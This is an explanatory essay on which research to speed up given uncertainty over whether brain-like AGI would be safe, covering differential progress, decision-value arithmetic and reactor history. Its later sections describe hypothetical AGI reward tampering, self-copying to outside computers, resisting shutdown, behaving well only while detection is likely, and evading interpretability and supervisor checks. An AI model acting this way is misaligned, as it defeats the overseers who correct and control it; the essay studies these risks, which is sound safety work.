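# Which AI Research to Speed Up When We Do Not Know Whether Brain-Like AGI Is Safe

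## Brain-like AGI and the idea of speeding up safer research first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can work things out and get things done across domains as capable humans and groups of humans do. Brain-like AGI would learn and make decisions using the same kinds of algorithms as the human brain. Nobody has built it, but neuroscience and machine learning both produce knowledge that could go into it, so the people who fund and carry out that research have some influence over whether and when it arrives.

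How they should use that influence is one case of a broader policy question. Selective acceleration, also called differential technological development or differential progress, means speeding up some research so that safer or protective technology arrives before riskier technology. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, a foundation in California, connected this idea to brain-like AGI. He argues that nobody can apply the policy sensibly to AGI without first finding out which designs would be safe.

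### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that a technology will probably get built somewhere, even if banned, when it promises large profits and needs neither rare materials nor big plants, because many states act independently and nobody can watch every laboratory. A leaky ban is sometimes good enough, as with ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal with other technologies, such as tiny machines that copy themselves in the open environment. He argued that people can still affect how fast each technology develops and perhaps which comes first. He advised them to delay the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. In biology, that means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors before biological weapons.

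Bostrom offered this as an alternative to slowing all technology, according to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*. Suppose, for example, that a weapon will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in fifteen, which leaves five years of exposure. If all research runs at half speed, the weapon arrives in twenty years and the defence in thirty, so the exposed period doubles. If instead enough people move to the defence to finish it in nine years, there is no exposed period. Slowing all research has advantages, such as allowing twenty years instead of ten to negotiate a treaty, but the weapon still arrives first. Bostrom also objected in principle to stopping technology altogether. He defined an existential disaster as one that destroys humanity or permanently cuts off its prospects, and never developing an advanced technological civilisation would count as one.

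Michael Nielsen, also of the Astera Institute, thinks the 2002 argument is too pessimistic about bans. He writes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that a lock on the door is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar, and that public opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed some nuclear technologies that could have made money. His objection corrects the emphasis of the original proposal more than it refutes it, since holding back dangerous work was half of that proposal.

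In the 2002 paper, Bostrom also listed superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, among the technologies to hurry. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that in the meantime a superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the interval between self-copying nanomachines and the defences against them. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would lengthen that interval if it helped attackers more than defenders, and he suspects that few people today would call work on it protective. Bostrom did allow an exception to his ordering. If superintelligence would be safer when reached by copying human brains into computers than by way of AI, nanotechnology might deserve to come first, because it would make the copying much easier.

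In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the proposal from technologies to ideas. They defined this wider policy, differential intellectual progress, as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress" (quoted in LessWrong's *Differential intellectual progress*). For AI, it means that work on the philosophical, scientific and technological problems of safety should outpace work on capability, so that safe superhuman AI arrives before any unsafe kind. Brain research fits the wider policy more naturally than the original, because a discovery about how neurons learn is not a technology, though it may bring one closer.

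Deciding whether a project is protective or dangerous can be hard. Nielsen gives the example of a shield against long-range missiles, which looks purely defensive but would leave a country with less to fear from striking first. Well-informed people have also given him opposite views of brain-computer interfaces, some calling them obviously protective and others obviously dangerous. He grants that flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft raise no such doubts. The doubts arise over the long-run effects of new technologies, which the idea of speeding up safer research first is meant to address. Because funders increasingly pay for work labelled as protective, he wants independent people to regularly re-examine whether that work deserves the label.

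### What makes an AGI brain-like

Byrnes defines brain-like AGI in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a fifteen-chapter series he has continued to revise through 2026. Some ingredients in the human brain and its surroundings give people common sense and the ability to figure things out. He is concerned with a scenario in which researchers write AI code with similar algorithmic ingredients, and the code does the same intelligent things for the same underlying reasons. The definition applies whether researchers reverse-engineer these ingredients from the brain or reinvent them without help from neuroscience. A brain-like AGI therefore need not imitate individual neurons or resemble any particular person.

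When a reader asked where the boundary lies, Byrnes replied that the most important criterion is whether the algorithm does "actor-critic model-based" reinforcement learning. He thinks finer details, such as the exact type of neural network, matter much less for safety.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, gets a score for the outcome, and adjusts itself to score better in future. The reward function is the rule that determines which outcomes count as good. A model-based system also learns how the world works, and can use that knowledge to predict where an action would lead before taking it. In an actor-critic system, one part (the actor) chooses what to do and another (the critic) estimates how well things are likely to go, so the system can learn from a promising or worrying turn of events without waiting for the final outcome.

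On Byrnes's theory, the brain does something similar, with the work divided between two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, the striatum, the cerebellum and some other regions, runs large-scale learning algorithms. The steering subsystem consists of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, whose inborn circuits supply drives and reward signals, such as that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. He holds that every human desire, including compassion and the love of justice, comes directly or indirectly from those signals. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 interview with him, *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, covers the same two subsystems as the learning and steering systems. Byrnes spends six chapters of the series arguing for this picture of the brain, and much of what he concludes about AGI depends on it.

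Byrnes argues in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* that understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI is dramatically easier than understanding the brain, just as an engineer can train an image-recognition network without knowing what each connection in the finished network contributes. Brain-like AGI may therefore not be remote, even though neuroscientists are far from understanding the brain. He puts the chance that AGI will be brain-like enough for his series to be very relevant at well over half, but adds "who knows, really". He also expects the line between brain-like and other AGI to blur, as the line between bird-like and other aircraft did. The Wright brothers learned a great deal from soaring birds, but they left out the flapping and used propellers, which airships already had.

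### Why a brain-like AGI need not have human motives

According to Byrnes, a brain-like AGI could think as people do without wanting roughly what people want, because its learning algorithms and its reward function are separate parts. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* describes a "reward function slot" in the source code, which the programmers could fill with anything.

Suppose that a trading firm and a university laboratory start from the same learning algorithm. The firm rewards its system whenever an account balance goes up, while the laboratory somehow reproduces the inborn circuits that lead people to care about one another's suffering. Both systems could become equally good at planning, conversation and science, for the same reasons that humans are good at them, but they would want very different things. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be more like the firm's system, and takes "radically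 nonhuman motivations" as his baseline. He says nobody yet knows what combination of code and training environment would produce an AGI that cares whether its own programmers live or die. He argues separately that nonhuman motivations would be dangerous.

The separation depends on Byrnes's theory being right. If much of human kindness came from the learning algorithms themselves, or from growing up among people, copying those algorithms would reproduce more of human nature than he supposes. He leaves some room for this by mentioning the training environment, but he gives the reward function the main role.

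Byrnes works on the safety of brain-like AGI because he sees it as a threat, not because he is keen to see it built. He added a passage to his opening chapter in June 2026 to explain this, since people often assume the opposite. He compares himself to people who work on earthquake safety, who don't do it out of a love of earthquakes, rather than to people who work on the safety of rocket engines, who probably love rockets. He calls brain-like AGI a "threat model", something to prepare for because it may come whether anyone wants it or not, and he expects that it would probably kill everyone. So when he asks which research to speed up, he is not looking for the quickest way to build it. He thinks that enthusiasts and opponents have the same interest in learning, in technical detail, what could go wrong and how to prevent it.

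### Other routes to the same destination

The best-known alternative to brain-like AGI is AGI built from large language models (LLMs). Developers train an LLM to predict text, then adjust it with further training. Most of the leading AI systems of 2026 are built on LLMs. Byrnes calls AGI built this way "prosaic", treats it as a separate category, and recommends safety research on both kinds. In January 2026 he explained why he thought LLMs were not yet AGI. His test case was founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. That judgement may soon be out of date, but his definition of brain-like AGI does not depend on it.

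Whole brain emulation would copy a particular person's brain, instead of a set of principles, in a computer program faithful enough to behave as that person would. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014) that a sufficiently faithful copy would keep the person's beliefs, desires and personality, so it would have human motives. Whole brain emulation draws partly on connectomics, the mapping of how neurons connect to each other. Partial brain emulation is a working copy of some of the brain's mechanisms, or the tools to make one, without a whole person.

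Research on emulation may also advance other technologies, an effect called spillover. In an article in The Conversation, Bostrom predicts that efforts at emulation will probably spill over into "neuromorphic AI" before they succeed even crudely. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, reports that he thinks this coupling is probably bad.

Neuromorphic AI overlaps with brain-like AGI, but the terms are defined differently. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, describes neuromorphic AGI as AGI based loosely on the principles of the human brain, and contrasts it with emulation of a particular brain and with AGI built from the ground up. Byrnes defines brain-like AGI by the algorithms it runs, whatever their source. If a team that had never read any neuroscience reinvented the brain's way of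 learning, its system would be brain-like in his sense, though hardly "based on" the brain. A system that combined a few mechanisms from the cortex with something quite unlike the brain's learning by reward could pass as neuromorphic but fall outside his definition. According to the abstract of Eth's paper, Bostrom ranked neuromorphic AGI as the least safe of the three types, but that ranking does not necessarily apply to everything Byrnes calls brain-like.

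### A funder with money for brain research

A foundation with ten million dollars for brain research might receive three proposals, one to map the wiring of a mouse's brain, one to work out how the cortex learns, and one to trace the circuits in the hypothalamus that underlie social behaviour. Each project might help medicine, but it might also help someone build AGI on the brain's principles, and the foundation does not know whether such an AGI would be safe.

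To follow Bostrom's advice, the funder has to know whether to speed up or delay brain-like AGI. If brain-like AGI would be safer than the AGI that other people will otherwise build, a grant that brings it forward lowers the risk. If it would be more dangerous, the same grant raises the risk, even though it goes to the same scientists and has the same medical benefits. If the funder rejects all the applicants, other funders will still pay for brain research, and which kind of AGI arrives first will depend on their choices. The three projects may also differ in their effects, since research that speeds up brain-like AGI need not help make it safe. Byrnes thinks people should first speed up the research that would help them decide what to speed up.

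Few of those who shape the outcome today reason in this way. Companies choose the research they expect to be profitable, and Bostrom built his case on the fact that commercial promise makes a technology hard to prevent. Some funders do consider risk. The Centre for Effective Altruism's donor lottery, whose winner directs a pool of donated money, helped fund the writing of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, and the Astera Institute funded later revisions. Byrnes observes that individual researchers mostly ask what will get them a job, a promotion, a profit or a prestigious publication. There are many thousands of them, they disagree about practically everything, and some work in secret military laboratories. A researcher who picks whatever looks interesting and promising, as everyone else does, moves the world slightly faster down the path it was already on. Curiosity has the same effect. Byrnes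 jokes that some neuroscientists claim on their applications to the US National Institutes of Health that they are trying to cure diseases, when they really want to solve a fascinating problem.

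## Does the safety question have to be answered first?

Byrnes's advice is deliberately circular: "We should differentially accelerate work towards figuring out which work should be differentially accelerated". His argument for it has four premises and a conclusion, though he does not number them.

1. More than one route leads to AGI.
2. The research that people choose now makes some of those routes more likely to come first.
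3. The routes differ in how safe the resulting AGI would be.
4. Nobody yet knows how they differ, and in particular whether brain-like AGI would be prone to catastrophic accidents.
5. So people should first speed up the work that would tell them which research to speed up.

### How well the premises hold

Byrnes lists several possible routes to AGI, including variations on brain-like AGI, whole brain emulation, systems like today's deep neural networks, and software built around stored knowledge and reasoning. He concedes that some will probably fail. Perhaps only one works, or LLMs will reach AGI so soon that the others never matter. One route may also lead to another. A clumsy AGI built from LLMs might be able to invent a better design within a year or two, and that design might be brain-like. In any of these cases, a funder has less choice over which kind of AGI gets built but still has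 some influence over the pace of development, and the amount of safety research done before a dangerous design appears still matters.

Early research choices surely have some effect on which route to AGI comes first, but one funder's refusal to support a project may delay a result by only a few months, or not at all, because other funders may step in. Byrnes thinks practically everyone in computational neuroscience and machine learning is trying to work out the details of the cortex's algorithm, and says he is "in no position to slow that tidal wave". He tries instead to promote neglected topics that would help with safety. A small funder probably has more influence on those topics too, because its money makes up a larger share of their funding.

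Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be far more ambitious, ruthless and competent than the mostly nice, sometimes weird LLMs people are used to. Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) gives a reason to think that the choice of design matters less. He argues that the basic problem is how much power a superintelligence would have or give its user, and that a perfectly obedient one could do enormous damage in the service of a doomsday cult. If he is right, giving an AGI kinder motives would remove only part of the danger. But designs may also differ in how many people could run them, which an evaluation of motives alone would miss. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AGI could work at human level on something like a gaming graphics card, which would let far more people run it than a system that needs a data centre.

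Whether brain-like AGI is safe remains an open question, even though some people feel sure of the answer. Byrnes expects it to kill everyone. Dileep George, an AI researcher who co-founded Vicarious and later moved to DeepMind, agrees with him about much of the technology. Both expect AGI to come from something like the learning algorithm of the cortex rather than from LLMs. George wants to find out exactly how that algorithm works, while Byrnes wants to prepare for the possibility that people like George succeed. Well-informed people can therefore agree about how AGI will work and still disagree about how dangerous it will be.

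Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the evaluation is accurate enough to change somebody's decision and carrying it out does no more harm than the better decision prevents.

### What an evaluation is worth

Suppose, using made-up numbers for illustration, that a foundation can either speed up brain-like AGI or hold back. Holding back scores 0. Speeding up scores +6 if brain-like AGI is safer than its rival and −10 if it is not.

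If the foundation thinks there is a 60% chance that brain-like AGI is safer, speeding it up scores 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 10 = −0.4 on average, so the foundation should hold back, which scores 0. With perfect knowledge, it would speed up the research only if brain-like AGI is safer, for an average of 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 3.6 points.

A real evaluation would make mistakes. Suppose it gives the right answer 70% of the time, whichever answer is right. It will then correctly report "safer" in 42% of cases and wrongly in 12%. If the foundation speeds up the research only after a favourable report, it scores 0.42 × 6 − 0.12 × 10 = 1.32. Without the evaluation it would score 0, so the evaluation is worth 1.32.

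Now suppose the foundation initially puts the chance that brain-like AGI is safer at only 30%. A favourable report from the same evaluation raises that to 50%, but speeding up the research is worthwhile only above 62.5%, where the expected gain equals the expected loss. The foundation would hold back with either result, so the evaluation is worth nothing to it. The evaluation would have to be about 80% accurate to change the decision.

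Evaluating the safety of brain-like AGI can also speed up its development. To find out whether it would be safe, researchers may have to work out part of how to build it, and other people can use what they publish. Nielsen thinks some work on AI safety has plausibly brought superintelligence closer and may have done harm overall. Suppose the evaluation causes 10% of the full acceleration, whatever the foundation then decides. At a starting chance of 30%, full acceleration scores −5.2, so this lowers the score by 0.52 with no offsetting benefit.

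| Starting chance that brain-like AGI is safer | Score for speeding it up at once | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of a 70%-accurate evaluation | The same evaluation with a 10% leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −5.2 | 1.8 | 0 | −0.52 |
| 60% | −0.4 | 3.6 | 1.32 | 1.15 |
| 90% | +4.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

If the starting chance is 90%, the foundation would speed up the research even after an unfavourable report, so the evaluation again has no value. With these scores, a 70%-accurate evaluation can change the decision only if the starting chance is between about 42% and 80%.

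The direction of the errors matters too. Suppose a stricter evaluation clears half of the designs that are safer and one in ten of those that are not. Its accuracy also averages 70% across the two cases (50% and 90%). A favourable report raises a starting chance of 30% to 68%, enough to change the decision, and the evaluation is worth 0.2 before any leak. A pessimistic funder should prefer this kind of test even though it rejects many good designs.

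Higher stakes require better evidence. If the loss were −100 instead of −10, speeding up brain-like AGI would be worthwhile only if the chance that it is safer were above 94%, and a foundation starting at 60% would need an evaluation that was about 92% accurate. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024) similarly wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about from AI in general, because the stakes are high and the basic case for danger is compelling.

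Byrnes probably belongs near the top row of the table, or above it, so an evaluation is unlikely to persuade him to speed up brain-like AGI. It could be more useful to people who would otherwise go ahead. If the true chance is 30%, a laboratory that speeds up the research without an evaluation scores −5.2. If it went ahead only after a favourable report from the 70%-accurate evaluation, it would score −0.84, which is still worse than holding back.

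To have this effect, an evaluation has to convince people who don't already share its conclusion. Byrnes expects that to take a long time. He doubts that researchers who had built their careers on a design would change course at once if he published a correct argument that it was unfixably unsafe, and notes that evolution and plate tectonics took decades to win wide acceptance. He gives this as one reason to start early.

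### Research that need not wait

The foundation needs to know whether brain-like AGI is safe only if the answer determines whether speeding up a line of research would be good or bad. If the research would be good either way, or bad either way, funders can act without waiting for the answer.

Better defences against engineered pandemics, for example, would make it harder for a hostile AGI to kill people, and they would be useful even if no such AGI ever appeared. Byrnes wants people to work on them alongside AGI safety. In a 2002 passage that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom also pointed to developments outside technology that are "beneficial in almost all scenarios", including peace, international cooperation, and traditions that help democracies prosper.

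Working out how the cortex learns would bring brain-like AGI closer, so it is the clearest case in brain research of a project that is good or bad depending on whether brain-like AGI is safe. Studying the inborn circuits behind compassion might help either way, though somebody would have to check what else it speeds up. Some projects are bad either way. Even if a carefully built brain-like AGI would be safer than its rivals, it would be reckless to release one with a reward function that its programmers had chosen for convenience.

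Research that helps either way also lowers the value of an evaluation, because it gives the foundation something better to do than hold back. Suppose it can spend the same money on pandemic defences, which score +1 whether or not brain-like AGI is safe. At a starting chance of 60%, the 70%-accurate evaluation would raise the foundation's average score from 1 to 1.78, so it would be worth 0.78, compared with 1.32 when the only alternative was to do nothing. A funder with good projects of this kind has less reason to make all its funding depend on the safety question.

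It can be hard to tell whether a project belongs in this group. Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance, but can imagine someone disputing this when a country develops them as part of a biological weapons programme. A funder should therefore look for projects that help by a wide margin in both cases, so that a modest mistake about the effects would not mean the project does harm on balance.

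### Whether the evaluation needs an evaluation

A funder who pays for an evaluation is speeding up one kind of research over another, so the policy requires the funder to know first that the evaluation is safe to speed up. If finding out takes another study, the same requirement applies to that study, and no work ever begins.

People can judge whether a study would help somebody build brain-like AGI by looking at what it would publish. That is easier than judging whether the AGI would be safe, which requires forecasting the behaviour of a machine that nobody has built. Byrnes has made the easier kind of judgement about his own work. He thinks the finer details of the cortex's algorithm are extremely helpful for building AGI and only slightly helpful for making it safe, and he tries to say as little about them as he can.

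The funder can also stop investigating once the remaining doubt would not change the decision. In the example, a foundation that starts at 60% should pay for the 70%-accurate evaluation unless it leaks more than about 77% of the acceleration, so the foundation need not settle a dispute among its advisers over whether the leak is 5% or 40%. For a foundation that starts at 30%, a 90%-accurate evaluation is worth 0.92 with no leak but does harm if it leaks more than about 15%. The evaluation is worth 0.61 if the leak is 5% and loses 1.53 if the leak is 40%, so this foundation should look into the leak before paying for the evaluation.

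Refusing to evaluate doesn't avoid the problem either, since a funder who holds back or spends the money elsewhere also affects which AGI comes first. But the objection does point to a real danger, which is that researchers could describe the work they already wanted to do as evaluation and continue it indefinitely. As a safeguard, the funder could write down beforehand which result would lead it to cancel or approve which grant. If it can't name such a result, the project may still be good science, but it is not an evaluation in the sense Byrnes's argument requires.

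### Judging a system that nobody has built

Some people will object that the safety of an AGI depends on details that nobody will know until it exists. Early judgements of technology have often been wrong. Nielsen's 2024 essay quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that most "first guesses" about how new technology would change the world were wrong. Nielsen also recalls Admiral William Leahy, a senior American military adviser in the Second World War, who had taught physics and chemistry and declared, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

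Waiting for better knowledge has a drawback, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980 as a dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars often cite this dilemma without engaging with the rest of his work. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes the loss of control to groups that form around a technology and develop an interest in keeping it.

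The history of nuclear power illustrates both sides of the dilemma. Most nuclear power stations today have light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. According to NEI Magazine, a trade publication, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes light water's success largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. By the end of 1960, the Navy had launched thirteen nuclear ships and was building thirty-three more. Light water therefore had a long head start when a civilian market appeared, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready.

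Cowan explains this by increasing returns, meaning that a design gets better and cheaper as people build more of it. He cites an estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and the second by another 4%. A design that is ahead can therefore stay ahead even if a rival would have been better had people built it as often.

Early comparisons did not settle which reactor design was best. In 1954 Theodore Stern summarised cost studies whose estimates ran from 6.4 to 10.3 thousandths of a dollar per kilowatt-hour, and warned that even this gap might fall within the margin of uncertainty. The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted more research before building the early civilian station at Shippingport, but lost the argument. Utilities then ordered reactors far larger than those they had experience with. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation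 produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor on order was 926 megawatts.

Cowan reports that people consider light water inferior to other designs, but he measures superiority by total benefits, not safety alone. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* goes further, claiming that reliance on light water, which it describes as not inherently safe, kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. The case is good evidence that an early lead can last, but weaker evidence that evaluating safety early would have led to a better choice. The best time to compare the designs was probably after engineers had run prototypes and before utilities had ordered dozens of plants. Some of Collingridge's critics similarly say that he divides the life of a technology too sharply into early and late, and leaves out the middle, when people can learn about it while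 they shape it.

AGI may arrive too suddenly for people to adapt along the way. George suggested in an interview that people will notice problems and adapt as AI gradually develops. Byrnes replied that hardly anyone pays attention to a new algorithm until it works far better than existing ones. He thinks the time between that moment and catastrophic danger could be a couple of years or none at all. The engineers, software and chips now used for LLMs could quickly switch to the new algorithm, whereas each nuclear reactor design needed its own plants. AI developers may be less committed to their present design than the utilities were, which makes it easier to choose a safer one but also easier for a dangerous one to arrive suddenly.

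Byrnes also doubts that problems would grow in step with the danger. People planning a coup usually wait until they expect to win, rather than starting with a feeble attempt and trying a little harder each time. An AGI that wanted power could likewise cooperate for as long as that served it, so a record of good behaviour would not show that it was safe. Partly for this reason, Byrnes fears that people may still not know whether their safety methods work even when they have AGIs to run tests on. If he is right, the objection that nobody can judge a system before it exists is much weaker, because building the system would not show whether it was safe either. His timings are guesses, though, and a slower transition would give George's approach a better chance.

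Meanwhile, people can find out some things from the design alone. Nielsen contrasts Leahy with the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, who warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. They relied on detailed claims about which materials would split and how a runaway reaction would follow, rather than a general feeling about explosives, and they were right about a bomb that nobody had built. Predicting an explosion may well be easier than predicting the behaviour of an intelligent machine, but the same kind of reasoning can rule out some hopes about AGI. Byrnes uses the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that learns a model of its game and plans with it. If its programmers set every reward to zero, it would act at random for ever and would never decide to help the ghosts in Pac-Man live better lives. He calls the example silly, but uses it to argue that such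 an algorithm will not be kind unless something makes it kind. He would like people who disagree to outline the program and explain where the kindness comes from.

### Waiting until we know more

Byrnes accepts part of the case for waiting. He says a lot of safety work will become possible only when people know more about the eventual design. He argues only that they should do the work that is already possible, partly because nobody knows how long it will take. Nielsen is also drawn to a "just-in-time" approach, in which people give up on long-range foresight and deal with problems that are imminent or for which they have strong models. He reaches no firm conclusion about it.

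That approach has worked well where accidents are quick, visible and survivable. Nielsen gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three crashed in the first year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft. He thinks this kind of learning works poorly when the harm is slow, hard to measure, or falls on people who did not buy the product. It would not work at all after a disaster that nobody survived.

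*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that we need urgent investigation and precautions if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, we will develop a technology we can't be confident humanity would survive. This is a good answer to people who treat uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. But it does not show that every investigation is worthwhile, since one that cannot change anybody's decision, or that leaks too much information, could leave people worse off.

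Collingridge advised making choices that people can correct later. Genus and Stirling list several of his suggestions, including keeping a range of technical options open and preferring options with low fixed costs when the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown. A foundation could follow this advice by supporting several approaches and funding uncertain projects a year at a time. It should be warier of a large facility, because the staff will have a reason to carry on after an unfavourable result. The advice is less useful for research whose main product is an idea. A foundation can stop funding a project on how the cortex learns, but it can't take back a published algorithm, so it needs to consider the risk before it makes the first grant.

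## How to judge whether brain-like AGI would be safe

Before its first grant, a foundation has to judge the safety of brain-like AGI from a description, because there is no machine to test yet. The description is enough for a first judgement if it covers the parts that determine what the machine would try to do. The procedure has five steps.

1. Describe the design at the level that matters for safety. What does the machine get rewarded for, and how does the program calculate the reward? The type of neural network matters much less.
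2. Trace the motives. For each thing the machine would want, find the part of the design that the want comes from.
3. Work out what could go wrong if a very capable planner acted on those motives.
4. Look for a known fix, meaning something that a programmer could write down and give good reasons to trust.
5. List the findings that would change the verdict.

In a 2023 post, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes wants a solution to give a strong reason to believe that the AI would care about people or stay under their control, while still being able to do scientific research at a human level. A design can fail this test even if no one has proved that it would cause a disaster.

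*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) distinguishes alignment from safety. An AGI is aligned if its motives are the ones its designers intended. It is safe if it does not cause an accident that its designers would call catastrophic. A misaligned AGI may be safe because it is too weak to do much harm, so any judgment of safety should also consider how capable the AGI will be.

### How a brain-like AGI would decide what to do

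Suppose a laboratory builds a brain-like AGI to design better solar cells, and rewards it each time a test rig reports a new efficiency record. On Byrnes's theory, the AGI would have a world-model, an actor, a critic and a reward function.

The AGI's world-model predicts what will happen next, compares the prediction with what happens, and corrects itself. The AGI gradually learns about coatings and furnaces, and about the laboratory's staff, who are one more part of the surroundings it has to predict.

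When the AGI considers an action, such as heating a film for longer, it uses the world-model to imagine the result, and the critic estimates how good that result would be. If the estimate is good, the AGI acts; otherwise it considers another idea. After it acts, the reward function scores what happened, and the critic learns from any difference between that score and its estimate.

Programmers often use temporal-difference learning for this. Suppose the critic assigned a situation the value V, and the AGI then received a reward r and reached a situation to which the critic assigns the value V′. The error is r + γV′ − V, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The critic shifts its estimate by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate. If it assigned heating the film a value of 2, and the experiment then ended with a reward of 5, V′ is 0 and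 the error is 3. With a learning rate of one tenth, the new estimate is 2.3.

The AGI carries out a plan only if the critic scores it highly, and the reward function scores the plan only afterwards. The critic keeps learning as long as the AGI runs, but the reward function stays as the programmers wrote it.

### Where its motives would come from

In a machine like this, every want traces back through the critic to the reward function, just as Byrnes traces every human desire to the steering subsystem. Besides the MuZero example, he supports his view of people with evidence from rodents. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability. Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, switched on one such group in male mice that normally attack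 pups, and the males groomed the pups instead. Byrnes expects that human compassion starts in the same place, but the experiment shows only that a few inborn cells can switch on caring behaviour in mice.

Byrnes (2025) also makes a philosophical argument in *Foom & Doom 2* that a system that only learns to predict what it will see and hear gathers facts, which alone do not determine what it wants. His example is a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. An onlooker with no social drives learns that people who stand there get ice cream after a few minutes, and will join only if he already likes ice cream. Most people also react to Ahmed himself. They feel sorry for him if he looks sad, or want to join in, because they have inborn drives to care about others and to fit in.

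A brain-like AGI without such drives would be like the onlooker. It might understand people very well, but Byrnes notes that hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking. He therefore expects "radically nonhuman motivations" unless somebody writes a reward function that produces something better.

Byrnes doubts that a good upbringing would solve the problem, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning after it left its training environment. He compares it to a child who behaves as the parents wish while living with them, then moves to a distant city and adopts whatever habits suit life there. He also rejects the idea that an agent that benefits from cooperating in 95% of cases will go on cooperating in the other 5%, because an agent with no inborn liking for cooperation could learn to tell the cases apart.

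### Which failures follow

The laboratory wants better solar cells, but its reward function is based on a reading from a test rig. A capable planner might find that tampering with the rig is easier than improving the cell. Byrnes calls this outer misalignment, where the reward function gives a good score to behaviour that the programmer did not want. His examples include a program that pauses a game of Tetris for ever to avoid losing. Programmers can repair each loophole they find, but he argues that a system which looks for clever new solutions will also find loopholes that nobody foresaw.

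Byrnes uses the term inner misalignment for cases where the reward function is right but the critic has learned something different. Suppose the programmers have set a penalty of 100 for copying the program to an outside computer. The AGI has never done this, and the critic has learned only that having more computing power usually leads to better results, so it values the plan at 4. The AGI carries out the plan and receives the penalty, which teaches the critic that the plan was terrible, but by then the copy exists. Byrnes thinks this kind of failure matters mainly when an action can't be undone, or when an agent deliberately avoids an experience that would change its wants, as people avoid an addictive drug. In other cases, he says, the reward function corrects the critic as the AGI goes along.

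Many different goals would also lead an AGI to seek power. The solar-cell machine can't improve its record if the staff close the project, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody rewarded it for staying switched on. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Byrnes does not think it is inevitable. It arises when an AGI cares about how the world will be weeks or years from now, since power gained today could help it shape that future. He thinks an AGI with no such concerns would accomplish little, and that a less careful company would soon overtake its makers.

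Programmers might try to prevent all this by having people score the AGI's behaviour and using a program trained on their scores as the reward function. Byrnes objects that the resulting reward can't distinguish between "don't do bad things" and "don't get caught doing bad things". Suppose a forbidden shortcut brings 1 point and the scorers deduct 10 when they notice it. If they notice it 30% of the time, the shortcut loses 2 points on average, so the AGI learns to avoid it. But it would score higher by learning to recognise when the chance of detection is below 10% and taking the shortcut only then.

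When a reward-trained system behaves badly today, its developers switch it off, change the reward or the training, and start again. Byrnes says this works well and will keep working for some time. It stops working once an AGI can plan around the programmers as it does around other obstacles, though demonstrations and profits could keep improving until then.

Byrnes is also sceptical of two checks that might catch the problem. The first is to look inside the world-model to see what the AGI is trying to do. But the world-model might contain millions of unlabelled entries and keep changing as the AGI learns, and a rival firm that skipped the inspection would move faster. The second is to have a weaker, trusted AI supervise a stronger one. If the stronger AI has spent six months developing a company's strategy, though, the supervisor can't judge one of its decisions without learning most of what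 it knows, and may change its own outlook in the process. These arguments show only that neither check is enough by itself, and Byrnes still supports research on looking inside AI systems as one part of a plan.

### Why Byrnes expects it to be more ruthless than a language model

LLMs have mostly seemed nice to the people who use them, but Byrnes thinks we can't assume the same of brain-like AGI, because its competent behaviour would come from a different source. Pretraining teaches an LLM to predict text. Its prediction of the next word is then also what it writes, so it behaves like the people whose writing it learned from. He thinks nothing in the brain works this way. A person who sees someone skateboarding does not automatically skateboard, but is more likely to want to if they admire the skateboarder.

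He supports this with an example that uses some made-up numbers. The chance that an LLM correctly writes a difficult proof when asked might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human ratings, and 30% after training on problems whose answers a computer can check. He concludes that imitation accounts for about 99% of the result, but on a logarithmic scale the figure is about 95%, because pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷ and the later stages multiply it by 300. In percentage points, however, the later stages account for 29.9 of the 30.

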